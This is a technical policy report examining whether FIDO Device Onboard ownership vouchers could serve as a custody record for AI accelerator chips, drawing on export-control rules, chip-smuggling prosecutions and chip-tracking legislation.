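# FIDO Device Onboard ownership vouchers as a custody record for AI chips

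## How ownership vouchers work and where they come from

FIDO Device Onboard (FDO) is a protocol for putting new computers into service without configuring them by hand. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association better known for passkeys, publishes it. A machine that supports FDO can leave the factory, pass through several sellers while still in its box, and find its current owner's server when it is first powered on. The machine and server authenticate each other, and the machine receives its software and settings over an encrypted connection. FDO relies on a digital document called the ownership voucher, which travels separately from the machine. Each seller adds a signature to the voucher that names the next holder's cryptographic key.

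An ownership voucher resembles a custody trail, which is a record of who held an item, in order and without gaps, that an outsider can check. Such a record might help governments track where AI accelerators (the data-centre GPUs and similar chips or modules that train and run AI models) end up. But the FIDO Alliance writes in the FDO 2.0 specification that the voucher exists only to connect a device with its first owner, and it puts any use other than onboarding outside the specification's scope. Whether a regulator could also use the voucher depends on how sellers create, extend and replace it, and on what each signature in it proves.

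### Building a machine before it has an owner

A manufacturer often builds a device before anyone knows who will run it, and the device may be sold several times before it reaches its destination. The manufacturer therefore cannot load the final buyer's keys, passwords and network addresses at the factory, and someone has to enter them on site.

Goodman (2025), in *Leveraging FIDO Alliance cybersecurity standards in support of IR8259*, explained why that is a security problem as well as a chore. Goodman, a Dell engineer who chairs the Alliance's FDO working group, described IT staff in a data centre as trusted, authorised and competent, working with proper tools on a secure network. The operational staff who install equipment elsewhere may have little more than physical access to it.

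FDO ties a device to the platform that will control it only when the device is installed. This is called late binding, a term borrowed from programming languages. The person who plugs the device in usually cannot choose the platform and may not know that FDO is running.

AI accelerators mostly sit in data centres, where, according to Goodman, the installer problem is mildest. His slides include rack-mounted servers in FDO's scope, and the FIDO Alliance's overview page, *FIDO Device Onboard*, also lists data-centre servers. But an operator of AI servers would probably adopt FDO to save labour, and could reasonably decide that its trained staff make FDO unnecessary.

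### Keys, signatures, hashes and certificates

The voucher uses a small set of standard cryptographic tools.

A **key pair** consists of a private key, which its holder keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The holder can use the private key to compute a **signature** on a message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature and that nobody has altered the message since. A valid signature is evidence that someone used a particular key, but it does not show who used it or whether the signed statement is true. The holder can prove current possession of the private key by signing a random number (a nonce) that the other party has just chosen, which rules out a replay of an old signature.

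A **hash** is a short fingerprint of data. FDO uses SHA-256 and SHA-384, which produce 256-bit and 384-bit hashes from inputs of any size. Nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same hash, so a device with little memory can store the hash of a public key and later check whether a key it receives is the same one.

An **HMAC** is a checksum that mixes a secret into the hash. Only a party with the secret can produce or check it. In FDO the secret stays inside the device, so only the device can verify the HMAC in its voucher. An outside inspector who obtains a voucher can check its signatures, but cannot check the HMAC unless the device takes part.

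A **certificate** is a signed statement that ties a public key to a subject. It is usually issued by a certificate authority that the parties relying on it already trust. Each FDO device has a private device key and a device certificate that contains the matching public key. The device's maker chooses the authority that issues the device certificate.

### From the factory to first power-on

In this example, a manufacturer builds a server with eight accelerators and sells it to a reseller, who sells it to a cloud company. The server as a whole has a voucher, and the accelerators have none of their own. The steps below follow the Alliance's eight-stage outline, with the resale spelled out and some detail added from the 2.0 specification.

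1. The maker installs FDO software and credentials in the machine. These include the device key, the secret for HMACs, instructions for finding a rendezvous server, a hash of the maker's own public key (the manufacturer key), and a GUID, a random 128-bit number that identifies the machine for one onboarding.
2. The maker creates the ownership voucher, whose contents match the credentials in the machine, and boxes the machine.
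3. The maker sells the machine to the reseller and extends the voucher: it signs an entry that contains the reseller's public key. The machine stays switched off.
4. The reseller sells to the cloud company and signs a second entry, with the company's public key in it. As the last key in the voucher, this is now the owner key. Its holder may onboard the machine, or sell it on and extend the voucher again.
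5. The company loads the voucher into its onboarding service. The service presents the voucher to a rendezvous server, which is a directory, and leaves a network address there under the machine's GUID.
6. A technician installs the machine and switches it on. It contacts the rendezvous server, proves its identity with the device key, and obtains the company's address.
7. The machine connects to the onboarding service. The service checks that the machine holds the device key to which the voucher refers. The machine checks that the voucher begins with the manufacturer key whose hash it has stored, that each signature leads correctly to the next key, and that the service holds the private half of the last one.
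8. Over an encrypted channel the company sends software, configuration and the credentials for everyday operation. It normally also replaces the machine's FDO credentials, apart from the device key and its certificate. FDO then goes dormant until someone re-enables it.

In the specification, step 5 is Transfer Ownership Protocol 0 (TO0), step 6 is TO1, and steps 7 and 8 are TO2, the onboarding itself. TO2 contains all the security measures it needs to work without the other two protocols, which only help the machine find an address.

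Steps 3 and 4 do not involve the hardware. The reseller can sign an entry while the machine is on a ship, or hand over the machine without signing anything. The voucher records a series of authorisations by key holders, which in an orderly sale will match the movement of the goods.

The parties to those authorisations are also anonymous by default, because an entry holds a public key and does not need a company name or address. The FIDO Alliance notes that sellers and owners can change their keys from time to time, which makes it harder for an attacker to use vouchers to trace devices from factory to site. A regulator would want to trace devices this way, so a custody scheme would have to build a private table linking keys to supply-chain identities, which the Alliance concedes is possible. The Alliance adds that the FDO owner role may or may not correspond to legal ownership.

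The rendezvous server is a poor substitute for a registry, a maintained list of each chip's current holder, even though owners report to it before their machines come online. Under the specification, it deletes an entry after an agreed interval, which the Alliance envisions as a day or two, or perhaps a week or two. It takes no part in TO2 and receives no direct report of whether onboarding succeeded. Owners can also avoid public servers, because FDO works on a closed network with a local rendezvous server, and version 2.0 requires every device to support finding one locally. A device that has another way to find its owner can skip the rendezvous step.

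An FDO voucher transfers trust along the supply chain from the manufacturer to the final owner. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) uses the word "voucher" for a different document, defined in RFC 8366, which a trusted authority generates on demand to endorse a device.

### From an Intel product to FDO 2.0

FDO began at Intel. According to the *Project Proposal* from LF Edge, the Linux Foundation's umbrella group for edge computing, Intel launched Secure Device Onboard (SDO) as its own product in September 2017. Intel released the software as open source in February 2020, after concluding that SDO needed a complex ecosystem of other firms to succeed and that an industry standard was the way to get one.

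The FIDO Alliance was already looking for such a standard. It had formed a technical working group on the Internet of Things in the summer of 2019, according to its *Intro to FIDO Device Onboard*. Templeton's *LF Edge Project Secure Device Onboard Becomes FIDO Device Onboard* reports that Intel offered SDO to that group shortly after open-sourcing it, and that the group accepted it as the foundation of FDO. *Onboarding the Future* (2025), the FIDO Alliance's guide for companies that deploy the protocol, credits Arm, Amazon, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm with developing the specification.

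The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard* (2020), a public review draft of version 1.0 dated 2 December 2020, already included a resale protocol. It also provided for devices and owners that do not support resale, so second-hand sale was an optional part of the design before launch. The Alliance launched FDO on 20 April 2021 with *Secure ‘Plug-and-Play’ Functionality Unlocks Potential of IoT for Industrial Use* (2021). In March 2023, LF Edge renamed its SDO software after FDO and updated it to match version 1.1, which the Alliance had published in April 2022.

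Version 2.0, dated 2 April 2026, mainly adds delegation. An owner can now sign a delegate certificate that allows another site to onboard machines on its behalf and limits what that site may do. The FIDO Alliance intends this for large enterprises, where a central purchasing office holds the owner key and uses it only to order equipment, while local sites put the machines into service with their own keys. This protects the owner key, which no longer has to be present wherever a machine comes online. It also makes the voucher a weaker indication of the machine's location, because the last entry still shows the purchasing office's key and no entry shows the delegate's key.

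Version 2.0 also changes the order of proof in TO2. Previously the owner proved its right to the device first, but now the device goes first. The Alliance reasons that a new device usually approaches an established service, so the service's need to trust the device takes precedence. One passage in the specification contradicts this order, putting the owner's verification first to protect less powerful devices against denial-of-service attacks. However, the device's proof is message 82 and the owner's is message 83, and the Alliance's list of changes gives the same order.

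Version 2.0 also drops Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), an Intel group-signature technology that let a device prove it belonged to a group of genuine devices without revealing which one it was. The remaining device attestation uses a key unique to each device. The Alliance acknowledges that this reduces privacy, because anyone who sees the same key in two onboardings can link them. This link is useful for a custody trail because the GUID changes after a normal onboarding. Without a lasting device key, an inspector would have little within FDO to help recognise a chip that had changed hands.

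Two smaller points about version 2.0 matter for long-lived records. Every signature, including those on voucher entries, covers a tag stating its purpose, so a signature made for one step fails if someone presents it in another. The Alliance has issued an application note on checking voucher signatures across protocol versions. The protocol does not yet include signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, but the Alliance expects to add them in an update to 2.0.

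### Is FDO an ISO standard?

FIDO Device Onboard (FDO) does not appear to be an ISO standard. The FIDO Alliance's current list of specifications contains no ISO number, edition or date for it. The Alliance's *Download FDO Specifications* lists both versions 2.0 and 1.1 as "Proposed Standard", which is the Alliance's own label.

ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Approved PAS Submitters* (2025) provides some further indirect evidence. It lists the outside bodies that JTC 1, the joint information technology committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), allows to submit their specifications for adoption as international standards. The list includes the Trusted Computing Group and the OpenID Foundation but not the FIDO Alliance. A specification can reach ISO by other routes, so the list alone is not conclusive.

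In June 2023 the FIDO Alliance (2023) announced that the International Telecommunication Union had adopted two FIDO specifications, UAF 1.2 and CTAP 2.1, as international standards. FDO was not one of them. It is a FIDO Alliance standard, and a government that wanted to cite it in a rule would have to refer to the Alliance's text and specify the version.

### Certification and use

The FIDO Alliance has run a certification programme for devices, onboarding services and rendezvous servers since September 2023. In its announcement, *FIDO Device Onboard (FDO) Certification Program is Launched*, the Alliance promised tests of conformance and interoperability, a security risk analysis, and third-party validation of devices. Certification provides useful assurance that a product follows the protocol, but does not guarantee that a seller's vouchers reflect its actual sales.

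It is hard to establish how widely companies use FDO. Edge Industry Review's *FIDO Alliance unveils new certification program* reported that Dell, IBM, Intel, Red Hat and VinCSS had begun to include it in products and services. Open-source implementations exist in Go, Rust and C. The Alliance's overview page gives no count of certified products or onboarded devices, and a vendor's support for a protocol is weak evidence of how many customers switch it on.

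Some current development work would make FDO easier to add to servers. The FDO client, the software on the device, typically runs in a Linux image of about 400 megabytes, which the manufacturer has to install and patch. Microsoft has built a prototype that moves the client into the machine's standard boot firmware and shrinks it to about 4 megabytes. The FIDO Alliance reports that, in a demonstration, the prototype connected securely to a server, downloaded an operating-system installer and booted the system with nobody touching the machine. Microsoft has said it plans to release the technology as open source.

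The FDO specification defines the voucher but not how one company sends it to the next, and as of March 2026 the working group was still trying to standardise that process. A draft Voucher Transfer Protocol, open for review, would give vouchers a common file format and transmission method. It would also standardise how a buyer supplies its public key to the seller, who needs that key before signing the next entry.

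## What a custody record for AI chips has to prove

A device uses its voucher to decide which server to trust, but a regulator looking for a missing accelerator wants to know which company has it, which company answers for it, and whose work is running on it. If a firm buys a server and runs it in its own building, the same name answers all three questions. But many firms rent their machines or the space that houses them, and a record with one name per machine may give the regulator the wrong name.

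### Title, possession, the right to operate and use

Suppose the cloud company in the earlier example leases its server with eight accelerators instead of buying it. A leasing company buys the server from the reseller and keeps **legal title**, so it owns the machine and may sell it. The cloud company puts the server in a third party's data centre. The data-centre operator now has **physical possession**, because its staff control the doors and could take the server away. The lease gives the cloud company the **right to operate** the server, which includes installing software and deciding who may log in. An AI developer in another country rents the eight accelerators by the hour and has **actual use** of them.

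Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The leasing company might sell its leases to a bank without anyone touching the server. The cloud company might move the server to another data centre under the same lease. The developer's contract might end and another customer's begin the next day, with a new account as the only sign of the change.

The FDO owner key for this server would probably belong to the cloud company, because that company has to onboard the machine. The last entry in the voucher would then contain the key of a company that neither owns the server nor has it in its building, which illustrates the FIDO Alliance's warning that the owner role may not match legal ownership. The earlier entries would depend on how the parties arranged the deal. The reseller might sign the voucher over to the leasing company, which then signs it over to the cloud company, or the reseller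 might sign it directly over to the cloud company at the leasing company's request. Either voucher would onboard the machine correctly, but the first would make the lease look like a second sale and the second would omit the legal owner.

Possession matters most for catching smugglers, since a smuggler needs the hardware but not valid title. An investigator would also need to know about the other three. Title shows who could lawfully have sold the machine. The right to operate shows whose help an inspector needs to make the machine prove its identity. As of November 2026, use can decide whether the machine needs an export licence.

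The designer of a custody record has to decide whether its entries describe ownership or possession, and keep to that choice throughout. If some entries record sales and others record deliveries, an outsider who finds a server with someone other than the party on record cannot tell whether it was smuggled or leased.

### What US export rules require

US export controls work mainly by licensing transactions. They cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of end user or end use within a foreign country. For advanced AI chips, a supplier already needed a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

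A chip in China may be there legally, because a licence requirement still allows approved exports. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. If licensed sales resumed, an inspector would need to match a chip to its licence as well as to its holder.

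In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which administers the controls, issued an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. The rule, which took effect on 19 November, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme the government never enforced, and replaces it with narrower controls.

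Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Recipients with US headquarters are exempt, but they must report monthly, according to Katten's *US Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule also adds a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities.

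Another control applies worldwide and concerns how the chips are used. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country, or owned by a parent based there. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. That would be about 94 servers of the kind in the example. Linked data centres that share work count together, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting the chips between them.

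If a foreign data centre starts providing that much computing power to such customers after the sale, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must obtain a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this holds whether or not the company that now has the chips took part in the original sale. In the leasing example, a new customer with a Chinese parent could bring the server under the rule if it also rented enough other servers. The server would not have moved and nobody would have had any reason to extend its voucher, so even a perfect record of possession would miss the change.

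The legal basis for controlling use is open to challenge. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently assuming that it needed new authority from Congress. The rule is open for comment until 19 January 2027, so its details may change.

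The rule also affects how much a record must contain about each company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters should obtain and keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must treat that as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead. Under Katten's stricter reading, the exporter is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. On either reading, someone has to trace the immediate customer to its ultimate parent, which takes more than the customer's name, and a public key in a voucher does not provide even that.

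### How diverted servers got past the paperwork

The largest recent prosecution involves Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged a senior vice president, a sales manager and a contractor with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Prosecutors allege that two of the men directed executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). Super Micro was not charged and says the alleged conduct broke its policies. The vice president has pleaded not guilty, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*.

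According to prosecutors, the records failed in two places. The Southeast Asian company did place the orders, so a sales ledger that listed it as the buyer would have been accurate. But the company was a pass-through, and the ledger would not have shown where the servers went next. Inspections were supposed to check that, but the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers for the inspectors, with Super Micro boxes and labels, while the real machines were on their way to China. TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War* reports that the indictment mentions an audit in August 2025.

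An inspector could detect the dummy servers by asking each machine to sign a fresh random number with its device key, which an empty chassis could not do. This check would not help if the smuggler left the genuine server in place and removed its accelerators, unless the accelerators had their own keys. It also would not have exposed the pass-through company, which could have held a valid owner key.

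In a second case, also from 2026, federal prosecutors charged the owner of Earthmade Computer, a private California company, with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China. According to NDTV Profit, they allege that he and others gave US manufacturers documents that misstated the servers' final destination. The servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore, which did not then require licences, and from there to the buyers in China. In one order, he allegedly bought 27 servers with H100 chips for about $7.6 million, or roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $300 million would buy just over 1,000 servers.

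The new licence requirement for Malaysia and Singapore would have obstructed that route more than a voucher would have. The manufacturer could have signed an entry accurately recording the transfer to Earthmade, and Earthmade could then have sold the servers without signing another entry, and every signature in the voucher would still have been valid.

A third case involves Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that Faisal's *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) describes as a real-estate front. The article counts it among four prosecutions filed between November 2025 and October 2026 against eleven defendants, two of whom have pleaded guilty. It describes a common route in which a front company buys the hardware, the paperwork names a buyer who never takes delivery, and a broker in Southeast Asia redirects the shipment. The $974 million total comes from a small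 outlet and is largely a sum of allegations, so the article is better evidence of the method than of the amount. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) counts five cases and mentions relabelled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

Knowing the customer's name may not show where the chips end up either. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer and faced allegations that it had helped supply restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues report that on 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies named.

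In the alleged schemes, the companies handling the chips were trying to hide where the chips went. This is a serious problem for any record that relies on each holder to report the next. An honest owner may report the theft of a server, but a front company that resells a server has every reason not to report the sale. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) has promoted a different remedy, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers for credible information about illegal exports. The Senate passed it in May 2026.

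### Proposals for a chip registry

Researchers proposed tracking AI chips before any of these prosecutions. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* describes how an authority could check that developers follow rules on large training runs. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the model being trained, and developers would keep evidence of how they trained it. The authority would also monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. Without that monitoring, developers could easily evade the other two measures by training on chips the authority did not know about.

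*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a chip registry backed by random inspections to help enforce export controls. Inspectors would use the registry to decide where to look, and the inspections would give companies a reason to keep it accurate. A later CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) by Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers, examined security features built into chips that could help enforce rules on their use. A voucher scheme would combine elements of both approaches, because sellers would keep the record and the device would hold a key that ties it to that record.

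The Chip Security Act is the proposal closest to becoming law. Its sponsors introduced it in the House in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro charges. The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, a bill-tracking page, records the vote as 42 to 0, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to attach the bill to the annual defence act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that the bill's text had changed little. Congress had not yet passed that year's defence act, though Eastland noted that it had passed one every year for half a century.

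The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The bill leaves the choice of mechanism largely to the department. A July 2025 draft from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists these options:

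- periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic certifications by a company with US headquarters, or its subsidiary, that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server;
- other mechanisms that the Commerce Secretary approves.

A voucher could support the first of these, because an auditor with a complete set of vouchers would know which machines to expect and could ask each one to prove its identity. It would support the second much less, because a company hiding a sale can keep an old voucher as easily as it can sign a false certificate. The draft accepts certificates only from companies that can show continuous and secure control of their chips, and a valid owner key is not enough to show that.

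Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so the company could move incriminating goods before the auditors arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the alleged use of dummy servers supports the objection, since notice would give a smuggler time to set them up. Rehman also thinks a year is too long to wait.

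### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him in technical discussions that they could implement the measures. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, notes that Nvidia put none of this in writing and did not respond to a request to confirm it. The claim therefore rests on the word of Foster, who has an interest in the bill's success.

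Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence that tracking is feasible. On 30 November the company said it would require "neoclouds" (specialist firms that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and that Nvidia presented the requirement as a way to combat smuggling and diversion. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the requirement covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery.

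Some of the association's doubts remain, however. Fleet Intelligence relies on an agent installed on the server, which sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence supports three generations of chips but provides cryptographic proof of authenticity only for the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The oldest, Hopper, includes the H100 and H200 chips in the smuggling cases. Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or explained exactly how it will check locations during audits. A smuggler can presumably also choose not to run the agent. Missing reports would be a reason to investigate, but only if someone knew that the server existed and should have been reporting.

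Other objections concern cost, privacy and competitiveness. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the bill could create new compliance costs for Nvidia. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, says location checks can protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. It also argues that the checks would help American exporters, because officials could approve more sales if they could check where chips were. Without the checks, the government has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese alternatives, and generous approvals, which allow large-scale diversion.

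That argument is plausible for honest customers, but it depends on the checks working against dishonest ones. It also applies only partly to vouchers. FDO uses ordinary signatures and hashes, so a voucher scheme would face fewer doubts about technical feasibility than location tracking does. But it would raise a sharper commercial concern, because a chain of named holders shows who supplies whom. Distributors may regard that information as a trade secret, and FDO's anonymous keys currently help protect it. A custody scheme would have to let a regulator see the names without showing them to every later buyer.

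### Six tests for the record

The rules and the prosecutions suggest six tests for a custody record, which require much more than FDO onboarding does. Here, "holder" means the company with physical possession. The record could list the legal owner and the operator in separate fields if they are different companies.

An inspector with a chip and its record can check whether the device is genuine, whether the holders are named, and whether the sequence of holders has gaps. The other tests require outside information, because a single record cannot show that no second record exists, that the latest sale has been reported, or that every other chip has a record too. The last of these, completeness, is the hardest to establish. It matters a great deal because a registry could be correct about every chip it lists and still omit every smuggled one.

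A custody record might correctly name the company that has a chip without showing which of its buildings the chip is in. Location checks can find the chip's approximate position, but they might not show whose chip it is. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not from Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city just across the strait. A regulator who suspected diversion would want both kinds of evidence, and would also need customer records to find out who was using the chip.

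| Test | What an outsider must be able to confirm | How a record could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine device | The record belongs to one particular accelerator, and the accelerator being inspected is that one. | A dummy server sits in a genuine box with a genuine label. |
| Named holder | Each entry leads to a real company, and the regulator can trace that company to its ultimate parent. | The entry contains only a public key, or names a front company. |
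| Unbroken sequence | Every change of holder since the factory appears, in order. | A broker takes delivery and resells the chip, and the record goes straight from the first buyer to the last. |
| One current holder | No other valid record names a different company as the present holder. | A seller signs the same chip over to two buyers. |
| Complete coverage | Every accelerator that the rules cover has a record, and a missing record would be noticed. | A seller registers 900 chips out of a batch of 1,000. |
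| Up-to-date record | The record changes within a fixed time after the chip changes hands. | The last entry names a company that shipped the chip abroad months ago. |

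## Creating the voucher and tying it to an accelerator

A custody record for an accelerator has to begin with evidence that the record belongs to only that accelerator. FDO produces this kind of evidence at the factory, when the maker creates a voucher that matches the credentials in a new machine. But the voucher matches the component that holds the device key, and in a server that component is usually not an accelerator.

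### How the factory sets up a machine

The FIDO Alliance describes an example procedure called the Device Initialize protocol (DI). A maker may use any other method that leaves the same data in the device and produces a matching voucher. Before DI starts, the device already has its device key. The maker has a copy of the public half and has created a chain of certificates that vouches for it. The device and a factory computer, the manufacturing station, then exchange four messages over a local network:

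1. The device opens the exchange. It can send a serial number or similar mark, which helps the maker find the machine in its own database.
2. The station sends the voucher header, which includes a new random GUID and the manufacturer's public key. The device generates a random secret of 256 or 512 bits and stores it with the GUID, the rendezvous instructions and a hash of the manufacturer key.
3. The device uses the secret to compute an HMAC over the header, and returns the HMAC without the secret. The maker combines it with the header and the certificate chain to form an ownership voucher with no entries.
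4. The station confirms that it has finished, and the device saves its credentials permanently. The maker should already have saved its own copy of the records.

The maker can now switch off the machine and box it. Ideally, the HMAC secret never leaves the device. The Alliance allows a maker to generate the secret elsewhere and load it, but the maker must then destroy every other copy, because anyone who kept one could produce a correct HMAC for a header the device never received.

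The "manufacturer" in this procedure is whoever runs it, which may not be the company that built the hardware. DI can happen later in the supply chain and in another building, if the device stays physically secure. For a server, the server maker would probably run it. The custody record would then not cover the accelerators' movement from the chipmaker to the server maker. It would also depend on the server maker's honesty, and in the Super Micro case prosecutors charged one of the company's senior vice presidents.

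### What the voucher contains

A voucher has five top-level fields. One of them is the header, which has six fields of its own.

| Level | Field | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Protocol version (`OVProtVer`) | Identifies the FDO version. It must match the version in the header. |
| Top | Header (`OVHeaderTag`) | Wraps the six header fields in one block, which makes them easier to hash. |
| Top | HMAC (`OVHeaderHMac`) | Lets the device confirm that this is the header it received at the factory. |
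| Top | Device certificate chain (`OVDevCertChain`) | Contains the device's public key and the certificates that vouch for it. |
| Top | Entries (`OVEntryArray`) | Holds the signed extensions, in order. A new voucher has none. |
| Header | Protocol version (`OVHProtVer`) | Repeats the version inside the part that the HMAC protects. |
| Header | GUID (`OVGuid`) | Identifies the machine for its next onboarding. |
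| Header | Rendezvous information (`OVRVInfo`) | Tells the device and its owner how to find a common rendezvous server. |
| Header | Device information (`OVDeviceInfo`) | Describes the type of device in text, so that the owner can choose the right set-up script. |
| Header | Manufacturer public key (`OVPubKey`) | Verifies the signature on the first entry. |
| Header | Certificate chain hash (`OVDevCertChainHash`) | Ties the device certificate chain to the header, and so to the HMAC. |

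The device keeps a matching set of values called the device credential. It contains the HMAC secret, the GUID, the device information, the rendezvous information, the hash of the manufacturer key, the protocol version and a flag that determines whether FDO runs at the next power-on. The device does not have to store its own certificate, because FDO takes it from the voucher. An inspector who has the device but not the voucher may therefore have to ask the manufacturer for the certificate.

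A new voucher carries no signature from the manufacturer. The signature on the first entry covers the header and the HMAC, so until the manufacturer signs that entry, only the device can verify that the voucher is genuine. An outsider could check that the certificate chain leads to a known authority, but anyone who obtained the chain could attach a false header to it. To list machines from the day of manufacture, a registry would need either a separate signed statement from the manufacturer or a first entry that the manufacturer signs immediately and that names another of its own keys.

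### Why the GUID cannot identify a chip for life

The GUID is a poor identifier for a custody record because the machine does not retain it after a normal onboarding. It is not secret, and the FIDO Alliance suggests that a maker might print it on the box as a bar code or include it in the shipping papers. But an inspector who copied the GUID from a box in Singapore could not use it to recognise the same machine after installation.

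For privacy, the Alliance requires the GUID to be a random number that does not derive from anything specific to the device. It rejects serial numbers as GUIDs because they last as long as the device does, and because someone who knows one can often predict others. A machine can report its serial number to its owner in an optional FDO message during onboarding, but a serial number is only text, and a counterfeiter can copy it.

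The device key survives onboarding and is much harder to copy, which makes the device certificate the only suitable lasting identity in FDO. A registry should index each device by the public key in that certificate, because one key can have several certificates. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, describes devices that ship with a vendor-endorsed identity key and says another party may issue its own certificate for that key when it receives the device. A regulator could in principle issue certificates for keys already in the chips.

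Even this identity can change. If the certificate authority revokes a device certificate, the device needs another key before it can use FDO. The maker may have built in a spare, or someone may have to program a new key. The registry would then need a record linking the two keys, or the same device would look like a new device.

### Trust on first use

During DI, the device cannot verify that the manufacturing station is genuine. It accepts the first station that sets it up and relies on that station's credentials from then on, an approach known as trust on first use. This is reasonable in a factory with controlled access, but weak if the set-up takes place in a reseller's warehouse.

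The open-source FIDO Device Onboard project publishes security guidance for this stage, although it wrote the guidance for the older Secure Device Onboard and has marked it as needing an update. The project recommends a dedicated computer and network for the manufacturing station. It also warns that an attacker could obtain a machine's true voucher while the maker's sales system receives a different one that is valid but incorrect. In a custody scheme, the maker could then unknowingly register the wrong voucher while the attacker held the one the machine would accept.

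A maker can rely less on the building's security by installing a certificate for the manufacturing station in each device beforehand, so that the device can authenticate the station. The maker must also verify that the device is genuine, which may require additional credentials, manual inspection or physical security.

Without write-once memory, someone might be able to reprogram the device after it leaves the factory and create a second set of FDO credentials. But some of the credentials must stay rewritable, because onboarding replaces the GUID, the rendezvous information and the key hash. According to the project's guidance, write-once memory is also small, so using it for FDO credentials may limit how often an owner can resell the device. For a custody trail, the best arrangement would be to keep a permanent device key in write-once memory and the other credentials in protected, rewritable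 storage.

Write-once memory does not protect against dishonesty when it is first written. An insider could leave some servers out of the factory's report, and those servers would still have genuine keys, valid certificates and permanent credentials. To find them, an auditor would have to compare the registry with the factory's output or its component purchases.

### Die, module, board, server or rack

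The maker also has to decide what counts as one device. The FIDO Alliance's glossary defines a device manufacturer as the maker of a "board-level" device. FDO normally onboards a machine that runs software and can reach a network, while export controls focus on the chips inside it.

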